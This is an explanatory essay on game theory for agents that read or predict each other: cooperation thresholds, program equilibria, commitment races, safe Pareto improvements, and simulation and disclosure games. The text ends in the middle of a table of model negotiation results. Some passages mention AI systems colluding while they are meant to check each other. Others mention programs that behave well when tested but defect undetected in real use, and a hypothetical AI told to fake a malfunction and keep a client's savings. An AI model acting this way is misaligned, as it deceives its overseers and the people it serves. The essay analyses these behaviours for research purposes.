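An agent that cannot prove what another agent will do, or simulate it in time, may still predict its choice correctly more often than not. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, we can calculate how accurate these predictions must be before cooperation is the better choice.

### The accuracy threshold

Suppose B predicts A's action correctly with probability p, whichever action A takes, and then does whatever it predicts A will do. With the payoffs used here, A's average score is

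- 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 if A cooperates
- 3(1 − p) if A defects.

Cooperating scores at least as well as defecting when p is 2/3 or more. B therefore has to be right at least two times in three, compared with half the time for a coin toss.

For other payoffs, let T be the score of a lone defector, R of mutual cooperation, P of mutual defection and S of a lone cooperator. A then compares pR + (1 − p)S with pP + (1 − p)T, and cooperating pays when

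p ≥ (T − S)/(T − S + R − P).

Many writers use payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which give a threshold of 5/7, or about 0.71. The threshold is always above one half but can be very close to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a two-player version of Newcomb's problem in which cooperating gives the other player $1 million and defecting gives oneself $1,000. The threshold in that game is 0.5005, so predictions barely better than chance are enough.

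Causal decision theorists would still defect if B has already made its prediction, whatever p is. The dispute disappears if A's choice causally affects B's, for instance because A's owner is choosing a program and B will base its forecast on that program. *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies* derives the same threshold for a repeated game in which each of the opponent's moves matches the player's previous move with probability p.

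High overall accuracy isn't enough if B misses every defection, as the stand-in model that always predicts cooperation does. A's choice has to make a difference to B's. A loses one point by cooperating and gains three if B cooperates, so cooperating is worthwhile if it raises the chance that B cooperates by at least one third.

### When both players are predicting

All of this assumes that B is committed to doing whatever it predicts A will do. If B can still choose after predicting that A will cooperate, it will defect, so A has no reason to cooperate, however accurate B's predictions are.

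Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, made both players predictable and resolved the dilemma by treating one as a leader and the other as a follower. The leader cooperates because it expects the follower to cooperate in return. But two similar agents have no obvious way to decide which should follow.

If each agent does what it predicts the other will do, they are like two Copycats, because their predictions would be correct whether both cooperated or both defected. DupocBot resolves this ambiguity with a proof, but two forecasters need some other reason to expect cooperation.

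### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

The philosopher David Gauthier worked on an earlier version of this problem in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), where he tried to show that self-interested people have reason to keep agreements. He compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always takes the action with the highest payoff for itself, so it defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people it expects to cooperate and defects against everyone else.

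MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* outlines the argument in two steps. First, acquiring the constrained disposition is rational because it brings the highest payoff achievable in practice from dealing with others who have it. Second, once someone has acquired the disposition, acting on it is rational.

The first step requires people to recognise each other's dispositions. Gauthier called people transparent if others can see their dispositions with certainty, opaque if others can't see them at all, and translucent if others can do better than guess but can't be certain. He thought real people are translucent, and asked how translucent they would have to be for cooperation to be worthwhile.

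Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let c be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and e the chance that a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained one when they meet. In all other cases both players defect and get 0. With the payoffs used here, constrained maximisers average 2rc − (1 − r)e and straightforward maximisers average 3re. The constrained disposition therefore pays if

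c/e > 3/2 + (1 − r)/(2r).

Successful cooperation has to be more than twice as likely as exploitation if half the population is constrained, and more than six times as likely if only one person in ten is.

Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined the model to allow for accidental exploitation, which can happen between two constrained maximisers if only one recognises the other. Suppose each player judges the other's disposition correctly with probability x, independently of the other player. Two constrained maximisers then average 2x points each, and constrained maximisation is the better disposition if x/(1 − x) is more than 1 + 1/(2r), where r is the share of constrained maximisers in the population. That requires an accuracy of about 60% if nearly everyone is constrained, 67% if half are, 86% if one in ten is and 98% if one in a hundred is.

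Franssen still considered the argument defective because it arguably fits only a single actor who joins a population of rule-followers. The formula takes r as given, but if everyone is rationally choosing a disposition, r depends on what they choose. When r is zero, a newcomer who becomes a constrained maximiser will never meet another and will occasionally cooperate with a defector by mistake, so nobody has a reason to be the first to become one.

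The second step of Gauthier's argument has a different weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether a player can be expected to carry out a visible intention when they would do better by ignoring it. In its view, conditional strategies are more convincing as designs for agents than as intentions, because a program follows its rule even when breaking it would bring a better result.

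### Players whose plans may leak

A player may also cooperate out of fear that a plan to defect will leak. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2013) give the example of two firms deciding whether to sue each other. Suing brings a small gain, g, and being sued costs a larger amount, L. Each firm discusses its decision privately with its board, but believes the plan will leak with probability ε. Each also believes that the other firm will sue too if it learns of a planned lawsuit. Neither firm sues if εL is greater than g. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might therefore benefit from spying on each other.

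In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, a player gains one point by defecting and loses three if the other player defects. A leak therefore deters defection if its probability is above one third. This is the same one-third difference as before, because the other player always cooperates with a cooperator and needs to catch a defector only one time in three.

Each firm only needs a belief about how changing its own plan would affect what the other does. It doesn't need to know the other's decision procedure, as a player in a program game does. The belief doesn't have to be correct, because a firm that wrongly fears leaks will cooperate just as reliably as one whose plans really would leak.

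Halpern and Pass leave open where such beliefs come from, and their main theorem rules out few strategies. It assumes that everyone is rational, that everyone would still believe the others to be rational after changing their own strategy, and so on. These assumptions rule out a strategy only if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some alternative. Cooperation survives because its best payoff, 2, is higher than defection's worst, 0. Defection also survives, because its best payoff, 3, is higher than cooperation's worst, −1.

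Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, use the idea to explain why people cooperate in experiments where selfish players would not. A player may worry, for example, that the other player will sense their guilt about defecting. They find that this assumption reproduces many regularities in how people play the Prisoner's Dilemma and several other games.

### Programs with partial information

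Duclaux and colleagues extend program games to partial transparency, in which a program learns something about its opponent's program but can't identify it exactly. For example, someone might be able to query an AI model without seeing its weights, or two agents might know only that they belong to the same model family. The researchers worry mainly about collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other, so they treat transparency as something a designer may want to limit.

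In their model, each program receives a belief, which is a list of probabilities for the programs it might be facing. The opponent's real program determines this belief, but different programs can produce similar or identical beliefs. Each program also has a caution level between 0 and 1. It adds up the probabilities of all the opponents it would cooperate with if it were certain of facing them, and cooperates if the total reaches its caution level.

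Suppose DupocBot believes there is a 50% chance that its opponent is another DupocBot, a 35% chance that it is a program that always cooperates, and a 15% chance that it is one that always defects. DupocBot would cooperate with either of the first two, which have a combined probability of 85%, so it cooperates at a caution level of 0.8 but defects at 0.9. It can now be exploited, because the opponent it cooperates with might be the defector.

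Duclaux and colleagues tested this with a library of eight programs. Two each take a fixed action, two are DupocBot and its mirror image CupodBot, and the other four run their opponent against test programs. One of those four copies what its opponent does against a program that always cooperates.

They compared behavioural signals, which spread an agent's belief about its opponent over programs that act like the real opponent when playing the eight programs in the library, with syntactic signals, which spread it over programs with similar code. Transparency is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes, from 0 to 1. Picking out one of eight equally likely programs takes three bits of information, or three yes-or-no answers, so a transparency of 0.5 corresponds to 1.5 bits.

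They varied transparency in steps of 0.01 and found all the equilibria at each step. They also simulated populations in which programs with above-average scores became more common. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

| Caution level | Behavioural signal | Syntactic signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
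| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. With a behavioural signal and a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it, although mutual defection remains an equilibrium. Below the thresholds, populations end up defecting, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycle and achieve mutual cooperation about a fifth of the time. The design probably contributes to the abruptness, since all the programs in a run share one caution level and switch actions outright when a belief crosses it.

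### Why the kind of information matters more than the amount

Signals with the same transparency can have different effects. At transparency 0.4 and caution 0.7, only the syntactic signal supports full cooperation, but at transparency 0.5 and caution 0.8, only the behavioural one does. Programs with similar code can behave differently. For example, DupocBot and CupodBot are mirror images, but only DupocBot cooperates with its own copy. A cautious program needs to tell the two apart, which may be why syntactic signals do worse at caution levels of 0.8 and 0.9.

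Duclaux and colleagues also prove that some kinds of information don't help players cooperate, however much of it they have. A player has "undetectable deviations" if, whatever program it submits and whatever belief that program receives, it could substitute another program that looks the same to the other player and takes whichever action it wants. If both players can do this, the pure equilibria, in which neither player picks its program at random, have the same outcomes as the pure equilibria of the ordinary game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

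To see why, suppose A and B have submitted programs that cooperate with each other. A could replace its program with one that defects but looks the same to B. B's program would receive the same belief as before and still cooperate, so A would get 3 instead of 2. The original pair was therefore not an equilibrium.

A library could contain eight programs in four pairs, where the two programs in each pair always take opposite actions. A signal that reveals the pair but not the program within it removes two of the three bits of uncertainty, so its transparency is 0.67. The only pure equilibrium outcome is still mutual defection.

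A much less informative signal can be enough if it reveals the right thing. Suppose the programs in the library Duclaux and colleagues used could learn only whether their opponent is DupocBot. This signal removes about 0.54 bits of uncertainty, which is a transparency of 0.18. Two DupocBots could then cooperate even at a caution level of 1, because the signal would identify each to the other with certainty. A player who switched to any other program would be detected and get 0 at best. More generally, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* that a single well-chosen yes-or-no signal of how similar two programs are can support every outcome that full access to the code can.

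If a program can tell a test of its behaviour, like a simulation, from reality, it can deviate without being detected. For example, it could keep its word in 10,000 practice negotiations and defect in the real one. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to the worry that AI models may recognise when someone is evaluating them.

### How far eight programs can be generalised

The thresholds in the table apply to one library of eight programs. An equilibrium there means only that no player gains by switching to another program in the library, but a real developer could write a new one. If the new program defected but produced the same signal as DupocBot, the cooperative equilibrium between DupocBots would disappear.

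A transparency of 0.48 represents more information in a larger library, about 1.4 bits with eight equally likely programs and nearly 10 with a million. The programs also receive their beliefs ready-made, while a real agent would have to work out from the evidence what its opponent might be. Duclaux and colleagues tested libraries of seven, ten and twelve programs only under full transparency, where at least 97.5% of the simulated populations in each reached full cooperation.

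The results also depend on how long a proof must be to show that another search failed, which is an unsolved question. The table assumes that such proofs don't fit within a program's budget. If they do, cooperation still emerges at high transparency. But at the higher caution levels, it also appears in some ranges of low transparency, disappears as transparency increases and then returns, so more information could remove a cooperative equilibrium.

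Duclaux and colleagues expect greater transparency to increase cooperation among the most capable language models too, but they acknowledge a large gap between their toy programs and neural networks. Their theorem on undetectable deviations is more general, since it holds for any finite library. For language models, it matters whether an owner could change a model's behavior in a particular deal without changing anything the other side can observe.

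## Would agents that read each other perfectly still fail to cooperate?

Agents that read each other perfectly can still fail to cooperate. If each program has the other's complete, authentic code and neither runs out of time, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but so are many other outcomes. The players also have to choose their programs before either program reads the other.

### The folk theorem

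Rubinstein and Tennenholtz each proved a folk theorem for program games. The theorem covers any average scores that the players can reach by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random. If those scores give each player at least what it could secure while the other tries to hold its score down, some pair of programs produces them in equilibrium.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means any plan that gives each player an average of at least 0, including mutual defection. At the extreme, one player always cooperates and averages 0, while the other cooperates only a third of the time and averages about 2.67. As with extortion through joint simulation, the disadvantaged player gains nothing by deviating, because the other program would then defect.

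The players still have to arrive at the same equilibrium. One player might submit a program for the equal plan, which gives each player 2, while the other submits a program for a plan that gives itself 2.5 and its opponent 0.5. If both programs rely on the identical-program trick, each correctly reads that the texts differ and defects. Both players get 0, although either plan would have given both of them more.

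### DupocBot against CupodBot

Proof-based programs can cooperate without having the same text, but two that are meant to cooperate can still fail to. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. It seems at least as cooperative as DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates, but it still defects against a program that always defects.

Critch and colleagues left the match between DupocBot and CupodBot as an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues proved that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, so DupocBot scores 3 and CupodBot −1. This holds for any proof budget, as long as both programs have the same one. The proof relies on a symmetry between cooperating and defecting.

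1. The proof system has one symbol for "cooperate" and another for "defect". Its only axiom about them is that one stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. Swapping the symbols throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.
2. Swapping the two actions throughout DupocBot's code gives CupodBot, and the reverse.
3. DupocBot searches for a proof that CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot. Swapping the actions in that sentence, and in the programs it mentions, gives "DupocBot defects against CupodBot". This is exactly what CupodBot tries to prove, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
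4. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But DupocBot never cooperates with a defector. Both searches therefore fail, and each program takes its default action.

Duclaux and colleagues build each program's name out of the two action symbols, so that swapping the symbols turns DupocBot's name into CupodBot's. If a sentence referred to a program by a plain code number, the swap would leave the number unchanged, and the new sentence would still be about the old program.

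Neither program misreads anything in this match. CupodBot really does cooperate, but no proof of this fits within DupocBot's budget.

### Which cooperative programs work together

Other designs are much better at cooperating with each other. Oesterheld considered four programs that cooperate with their own copies: DupocBot, PrudentBot, ε-grounded FairBot and CIMCIC, which looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent will too. Any two of them also cooperate with each other, and each such pair is an equilibrium. CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, doesn't cooperate with any of the four.

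The arguments for most of the pairings rely on Löb's theorem, but CIMCIC's match with FairBot needs only a simple one. FairBot either cooperates outright or copies what CIMCIC does, so its code directly implies that if CIMCIC cooperates, FairBot will too. CIMCIC finds a proof of this and cooperates, so FairBot also cooperates.

PrudentBot has to tolerate FairBot's occasional cooperation with defectors. If ε is 0.01, PrudentBot must accept a proof that FairBot defects against defectors at least 99% of the time. A PrudentBot that required a higher rate would defect against FairBot, which would then cooperate with it only 1% of the time.

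Oesterheld mostly ignores limits on proof length. When Duclaux and colleagues impose them, the outcomes of PrudentBot's matches with CIMCIC, DupocBot and a copy of itself depend on how long a proof must be to show that a search failed, which is an unsolved question. For the same reason, CIMCIC's match with CupodBot could end in three ways: both cooperate, both defect, or only CupodBot cooperates.

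### Which equilibrium a population reaches

The folk theorem shows which equilibria exist, but not which ones players are likely to reach. Duclaux and colleagues studied this with their library of eight programs, each of which had full access to its opponent's code. They found some equilibria with full cooperation, others with full defection, and one in which players choose at random among three programs. In that one, both players cooperate about 61% of the time and each gets an average payoff of 1.5.

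All 1,000 simulated populations, each starting with a random mixture of the eight programs, ended up cooperating fully. DupocBot survived in all of them, usually alongside the unconditional cooperator and a program that copies what its opponent does against an unconditional cooperator.

The result was slightly weaker in a library of ten programs, where 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. One of the two added programs cooperates with every program except DupocBot, including unconditional defectors, so defectors get 3 from meeting it while DupocBot gets 0. If this makes DupocBot rare in a population of defectors, DupocBot scores above 0 only when it meets a copy of itself, and it recovers very slowly. In 23 of the 1,000 populations, every program was still defecting when the simulation ended. In the original library, the share of populations that reached full cooperation also drops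 if the budget has room for proofs that a search failed, to 95.9%.

These simulations are good evidence that agents can escape mutual defection, even though it remains an equilibrium. But they test an easy version of the problem. None of the eight programs acts at random, so the only outcomes that give both players at least 0 are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both players prefer cooperation. A population also gets many chances to discard programs that do badly, while two AI systems negotiating a single large deal might get only one.

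### When each side wants the larger share

The problem is harder when the players disagree about which equilibrium is best. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two people whose AI assistants are trying to arrange a meeting. The meeting happens only if both assistants choose the same slot.

| Slot both choose | First person's payoff | Second person's payoff |
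|---|---|---|
| **Slot 1** | 3 | 1 |
| **Slot 2** | 1 | 3 |
| **Slot 3** | 1 | 1 |

If the assistants choose different slots, both people get 0.

The first person could submit a program, Haggler, that picks slot 1 unless the other program's code is exactly "always slot 2". The second person could submit the mirror image, which picks slot 2 unless the other program's code is exactly "always slot 1". Each Haggler reads the other's code, which also picks its own side's preferred slot by default. But neither finds the exact text that would make it switch, so they pick different slots and the two people don't meet.

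A person could instead submit the unconditional demand. If the other person submits Haggler with probability q and the unconditional demand otherwise, the demand earns 3q on average, because it gets 3 when Haggler gives in and 0 against another demand. Haggler earns 1 − q on average, because it gets 1 by giving in to the demand and 0 against another Haggler. The demand is therefore better whenever q is above one quarter. If both people think q is that high, both will submit the demand, and again both get 0.

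The programs in this example can read each other perfectly, but each person had to choose a program without knowing which one the other would submit. Both made the best choice given their beliefs, but those beliefs were wrong. A more flexible program would have avoided the clash, but an opponent who expected flexibility could have exploited it.

### The race to commit

If the second person could see the first person's program, "always slot 1", before choosing, they would avoid the clash by choosing slot 1 and get 1 instead of 0. But the first person would then get 3 for committing first. The agent whose program is read therefore benefits, which gives each agent a reason to commit before it learns what the other has done.

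The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo calls this a commitment race. An agent can fall behind through its reasoning as well as in clock time. If it works out what another agent will demand before settling its own policy, it may give in, even if the two never communicate. Agents are therefore under pressure to commit early, when they have thought least about the consequences. For example, two agents might each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but have slightly different ideas of what is fair. If they meet years later, each may think the other is demanding too much, and neither can back down.

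Even a short delay in reading each other can lead AIs into conflict. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni imagines two AIs that can each build a successor committed to demanding 60% of a contested resource. If it takes time to verify what the other has built, both may lock in the demand before either discovers the conflict.

Yudkowsky doubts that sensible agents would get caught in such a race, because they would not simply give in to a commitment. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, and one of them considers $5 each fair. If the other demands $6, the first can accept with a probability just below 5/6. The second agent then earns slightly less than $5 on average, so it gains nothing by committing to the demand early. If the agents honestly disagree about what is fair, they lose about one deal in six instead of every deal.

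This works if the agent making the demand can foresee the response, and reading the other agent would help it do so. It is less clear how to extend the rule to more complicated negotiations. Dai, who has thought about the problem since 2009, is not sure that a good general solution exists, and Yudkowsky agreed that he could not derive one from first principles. Kokotajlo hopes that advanced systems will handle the problem gracefully, but worries that some might make bad commitments before they can reason this well.

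### Making disagreement less costly

Another approach lets agents keep their conflicting demands but makes a clash less harmful. A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off. A safe Pareto improvement does this no matter which strategies the parties would otherwise have used. For example, two countries that would go to war over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as the war would have. Both would avoid the harm of fighting.

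Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022), for players who send representatives to act for them. They looked for instructions that would help every player without anyone having to estimate how the representatives would play.

DiGiovanni and colleagues adapt it to programs that read each other. Their "renegotiation programs" work as follows.

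1. Each program contains a default program, such as "always slot 1", and a rule for replacing bad outcomes.
2. It checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program. If not, it plays its default.
3. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
4. If the defaults would clash and both rules give the same replacement, such as slot 3, both programs carry out the replacement. Otherwise they play their defaults.

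In the scheduling example, this raises each person's payoff from 0 to 1. But the two people might want different replacements, which would recreate the original dispute. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a set of replacements it would accept, and the set can depend on the other program's code. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap.

They prove that, under certain assumptions, players have no reason to avoid programs that guarantee each of them at least their worst payoff from any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off. In the scheduling example, the guaranteed payoff is 1 for each player, although tossing a coin between slots 1 and 2 would give each an average of 2. The guarantee doesn't help when two agents divide $10 and get nothing if they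 disagree, because the worst efficient outcome for each is $0. It matters most when disagreement is worse than surrender, as it would be in a devastating war.

The assumptions are demanding. Players must choose their programs simultaneously, know each other's payoffs and be able to verify exactly how the other program would have responded to different code. They must also be certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate.

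DiGiovanni has since written that the set-based program needs reworking because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which others can exploit. In the scheduling example, once slot 3 is available as a fallback, a person who would have given in and received 1 can insist on their favourite slot and still get at least 1. The other person, who would have got 3, now gets only 1. A possible fix is to offer the fallback only to programs that bargain no harder because of it. DiGiovanni is also studying what happens when one side commits first, which the 2024 proof doesn't cover.

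A "surrogate goal" might require less verification. An agent gives its successor a new goal that the successor values slightly more than the original one, so that anyone making threats will target the new goal. For example, the successor might care about preserving a worthless file. If negotiations fail, the other side carries out its threat by deleting the file instead of destroying something that matters to the original agent. The other side might only have to verify that the successor has this goal, not how it would have bargained without it. But DiGiovanni warns that a surrogate goal may work only if the agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) address how to build such goals into agents based on language models in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*.

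## When does an agent gain from being hard to read?

A program that wants others to cooperate with it has a reason to be easy to read, but in a contest a readable player loses. Suppose two people play matching pennies, where the matcher wins if both coins show the same side, the mismatcher wins if they differ, and the loser of each round pays the winner $1. A mismatcher who shows heads 60% of the time loses an average of 20 cents a round to a matcher who knows this and always shows heads. A mismatcher who tosses a fair coin breaks even on average, however well the matcher knows their habits. But a matcher who could foresee each toss would win every round, so the mismatcher has to hide the result as well as randomise.

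Being hard to read hurts an agent when another player has to trust it. If a lender can't tell whether a borrower will repay, the lender keeps the money and neither of them profits.

### Paying to simulate the other player

Kovařík and colleagues study games in which one player can give up a fixed amount of its payoff to simulate the other before choosing. The simulation is always accurate, and the simulated player can't detect it.

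In the main example, Alice is considering letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the AI cooperates, it earns $50,000, which she and Bobble split. But Bobble may have told the AI to fake a malfunction and take the whole $150,000. Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the AI, then trust it only if it cooperates in the simulation. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

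| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts blindly** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

If Alice can't simulate, Bobble does better by defecting whenever she trusts it, so she walks out. Simulation helps, but it doesn't make Bobble completely reliable. If Bobble always cooperated, Alice would save the $7,000 by trusting it blindly, and Bobble would then do better by defecting. In the cooperative equilibrium, both sides randomise:

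- Bobble defects 7% of the time. Simulating saves Alice $100,000 whenever it catches a defection, so at this rate it is worth exactly what it costs.
- Alice simulates five times in six and otherwise trusts blindly. Defecting then earns Bobble $150,000 one time in six, which averages $25,000, the same as cooperating.

Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. The old outcome is still an equilibrium. If Alice expects Bobble to defect more than 72% of the time, the chance that a simulation will show Bobble cooperating is too small to justify its $7,000 cost, so she walks out.

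When simulation costs less, Bobble defects less often, by one percentage point for each $1,000 off the price. Alice still simulates five times in six, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble's payoffs don't depend on what she pays the programmer. Alice averages $23,750 if simulation costs $1,000 and $6,250 if it costs $15,000. Above $20,000 she never simulates, and cooperation is lost. Bobble averages $25,000 at any positive price below $20,000, so it gains from making its AI cheap enough to check but has no reason to make it any cheaper.

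Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose both players would do better than in any equilibrium of the original game if one of them could openly commit to an action. Then, except in some games with tied payoffs, letting the other player simulate that player with little effort creates an equilibrium that is better for both.

But when one player's gain is always the other's loss, as in matching pennies, only the simulator can benefit. Simulation can also hurt the simulator, as in the earlier game where B switched to an action that was better for B because it knew A was simulating it.

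Cheap simulation can even hurt both players. Suppose two partners could found a successful company, after which one would put the profit in an account with a four-letter password. There are 456,976 possible passwords, and a wrong guess would send the other partner to jail, so the money is safe without simulation. But if the other partner could cheaply simulate the choice of password, they would steal the money. The first partner foresees this and refuses to start the company. In some other games, both players profit only if simulation has an intermediate cost, because one would opt out if simulation never happened and the other would opt out if it always did.

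### Simulated players with hidden dice

In these examples, the simulation reveals even the outcome of the other player's random choices. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) instead studies games where the simulator learns the probability of each action but not which one the other player will take.

In their example, Bob sends a robot to borrow $100,000 from Alice. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each make $20,000. If it defects, Bob keeps her $100,000. Alice can pay $2,000 to simulate the robot.

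Suppose Bob is about to submit a robot that always cooperates. He would do better with one that cooperates 99% of the time, because Alice would still lend after seeing this. By the same reasoning, he would keep lowering the rate to about 83%, where her expected profit from lending falls to zero. At that rate she can't recover the $2,000 cost of simulating, so she has no reason to simulate. If she doesn't simulate, Bob has no reason to cooperate at all, and she keeps her money. Kovařík and colleagues prove that this kind of simulation can't produce an equilibrium better for both players in any game where the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting.

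Cooperation returns if Alice can also offer a safer loan, as long as the robot can't tell which loan it has received. Suppose the safer loan earns Alice and Bob $10,000 each if the robot cooperates and limits Alice's loss to $25,000 if it defects. Bob keeps the robot's cooperation rate at about 88%, because below that Alice would switch to the safer loan, and he would lose more from the switch than he would gain by cheating slightly more often. Alice's expected profit from the full loan is then nearly $6,000, enough to pay for a simulation. In equilibrium, Bob submits this robot 92% of the time and one that always defects 8% of the time. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise makes the safer loan without checking. She averages about $3,400 and Bob about $17,000.

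Hidden randomness also keeps a simulator from stealing a password. If the partner generates the password at random, a simulation will show only that it is random. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in some games simulation can make both players better off only if it doesn't reveal random choices. An agent in such a game wants others to be able to read its intentions but not its passwords.

Bob may be able to influence how much it costs Alice to simulate his robot. Kovařík and colleagues suggest that he might obscure the robot's design if he and Alice are adversaries, but make it easier to understand, or even pay part of the cost, if he wants her trust.

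### When silence gives an agent away

An agent may also have private facts to protect, such as the strength of its army or the most it would pay, but keeping quiet doesn't always protect them. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) builds on what economists call the unraveling argument, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, both economists, each published in 1981.

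Suppose a country's military strength is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. The country wants others to think it is strong, and it can prove its strength for free.

1. If no country proved anything, others would assume an average strength of 5.5. Countries with a strength of 6 or more would therefore prove it.
2. Silence would then suggest a strength between 1 and 5, which averages 3. Countries with a strength of 4 or 5 would prove it too.
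3. Silence would now suggest an average of 2, so a country of strength 3 would speak up, and then one of strength 2. Only the weakest country has nothing to gain from proof, and its silence gives it away.

The argument weakens if proof takes substantial resources. If a country must give up the equivalent of two points to prove its strength, unraveling stops at 5. A country of strength 5 would be left with 3, which it already gets by staying silent.

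Unraveling also stops early if others aren't sure that the country could prove its strength. Suppose half of all countries can't. The average strength of a silent country is then about 4.6, so countries with a strength of 4 or less can hide among those that have no proof. If nobody can verify anything, a strong country can't distinguish itself from a weak one that makes the same claim.

DiGiovanni and Clifton focus on a different obstacle, the risk that the evidence also exposes a weakness. In their example, country 1 offers country 2 a share of a disputed territory, and the two go to war if country 2 refuses. Suppose the whole territory is worth 1, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and country 2 would win with probability 0.7 if its army is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Country 1 thinks there is a 60% chance that the army is strong.

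A strong country 2 expects 0.6 from war, so it will accept 0.6, and a weak one will accept 0.2. Country 1 keeps 0.4 if it offers 0.6, but averages 0.44 if it offers 0.2, even though a strong country 2 will refuse and fight. So it offers 0.2, and war breaks out 60% of the time.

A strong country 2 could invite inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. Country 1 would then offer 0.6, which is no better for country 2 than fighting, and launch a sneak attack on the weak point. If the attack takes away a further 0.1, country 2 is better off keeping the inspectors out and going to war.

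### Revealing information on conditions

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution, country 2 reveals everything only if country 1 has committed to offer a share equal to country 2's real chance of winning and not to exploit the weak point. A strong country 2 then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and a weak one gets 0.3 instead of 0.2. Country 1's average rises from 0.44 to 0.46. All of them gain because they avoid the losses of war.

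They prove that agents able to make such conditional commitments can reach any efficient outcome in equilibrium, as long as each agent gets at least the lowest payoff the others could force on it. They also write a program that does this, based on ε-grounded FairBot. It usually reveals its private information only if its opponent's program reveals its own and carries out its side of the deal.

If country 2 could prove its strength without showing the weak point, unraveling would work and conditions would be unnecessary. AI systems may find it hard to reveal their strengths without also revealing their weaknesses. In a longer version of the paper, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), DiGiovanni and Clifton warn that a neural network may have no cleanly separate modules, so sharing all its parameters could expose exploitable information.

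The conditional program has a similar problem, because an opponent that reads its code may find the private information before any condition applies. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would inspect each other's full code and report only what the agents had agreed to reveal. If a copy tried to send anything else, the box would delete its contents.

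Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, gives three reasons why even very capable AI systems might remain hard for one another to read. An agent that stops to build a more transparent successor could fall behind its rivals. Early systems might be able to start a war before they can inspect one another. And learning how willing a complex system is to fight might require simulations that take a lot of computing power. Even with perfect disclosure, agents could still commit to incompatible demands before they have read each other.

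### What a negotiator gives away

A negotiator's most obvious secret is its reservation price, the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept (*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, 2026). *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a buyer who hopes to pay $500 but would go up to $1,000. The buyer's agent needs to know the $1,000 limit to decide when to walk away, but a seller's agent that learned it could hold out for nearly $1,000. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) analyses the extreme case, where the other side uses whatever it learns to leave an agent no better off than walking away would. In some equilibria, an agent that can prove its private information does worse than if it could prove nothing.

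An agent that lets others inspect it can no longer bluff. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation test for language models, requires each agent to estimate the other's reservation price while revealing nothing private in its messages. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller called $1.95 a fair price when it could have accepted $1.29. A buyer who could read the seller's instructions would have ignored that claim.

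Third, a readable agent exposes its mistakes. Access to a model's weights makes it easier to find inputs that cause the model to act against its owner's interests.

Experiments with current models only partly support the idea that a negotiator should hide its limit (its reservation price). Miceli-Barone and colleagues had five models each bargain with a copy of itself over ten cheap goods, such as rice and soap, for up to six rounds. The table shows the share of the available gains that an agent won when its limit was hidden and when the other side knew it. In both cases, the agent didn't know the other side's limit.

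| Model | Buyer, limit hidden | Buyer, limit known | Seller, limit hidden | Seller, limit known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 53% | 70% | 47% | 68% |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 52% | 69% | 46% | 64% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 49% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
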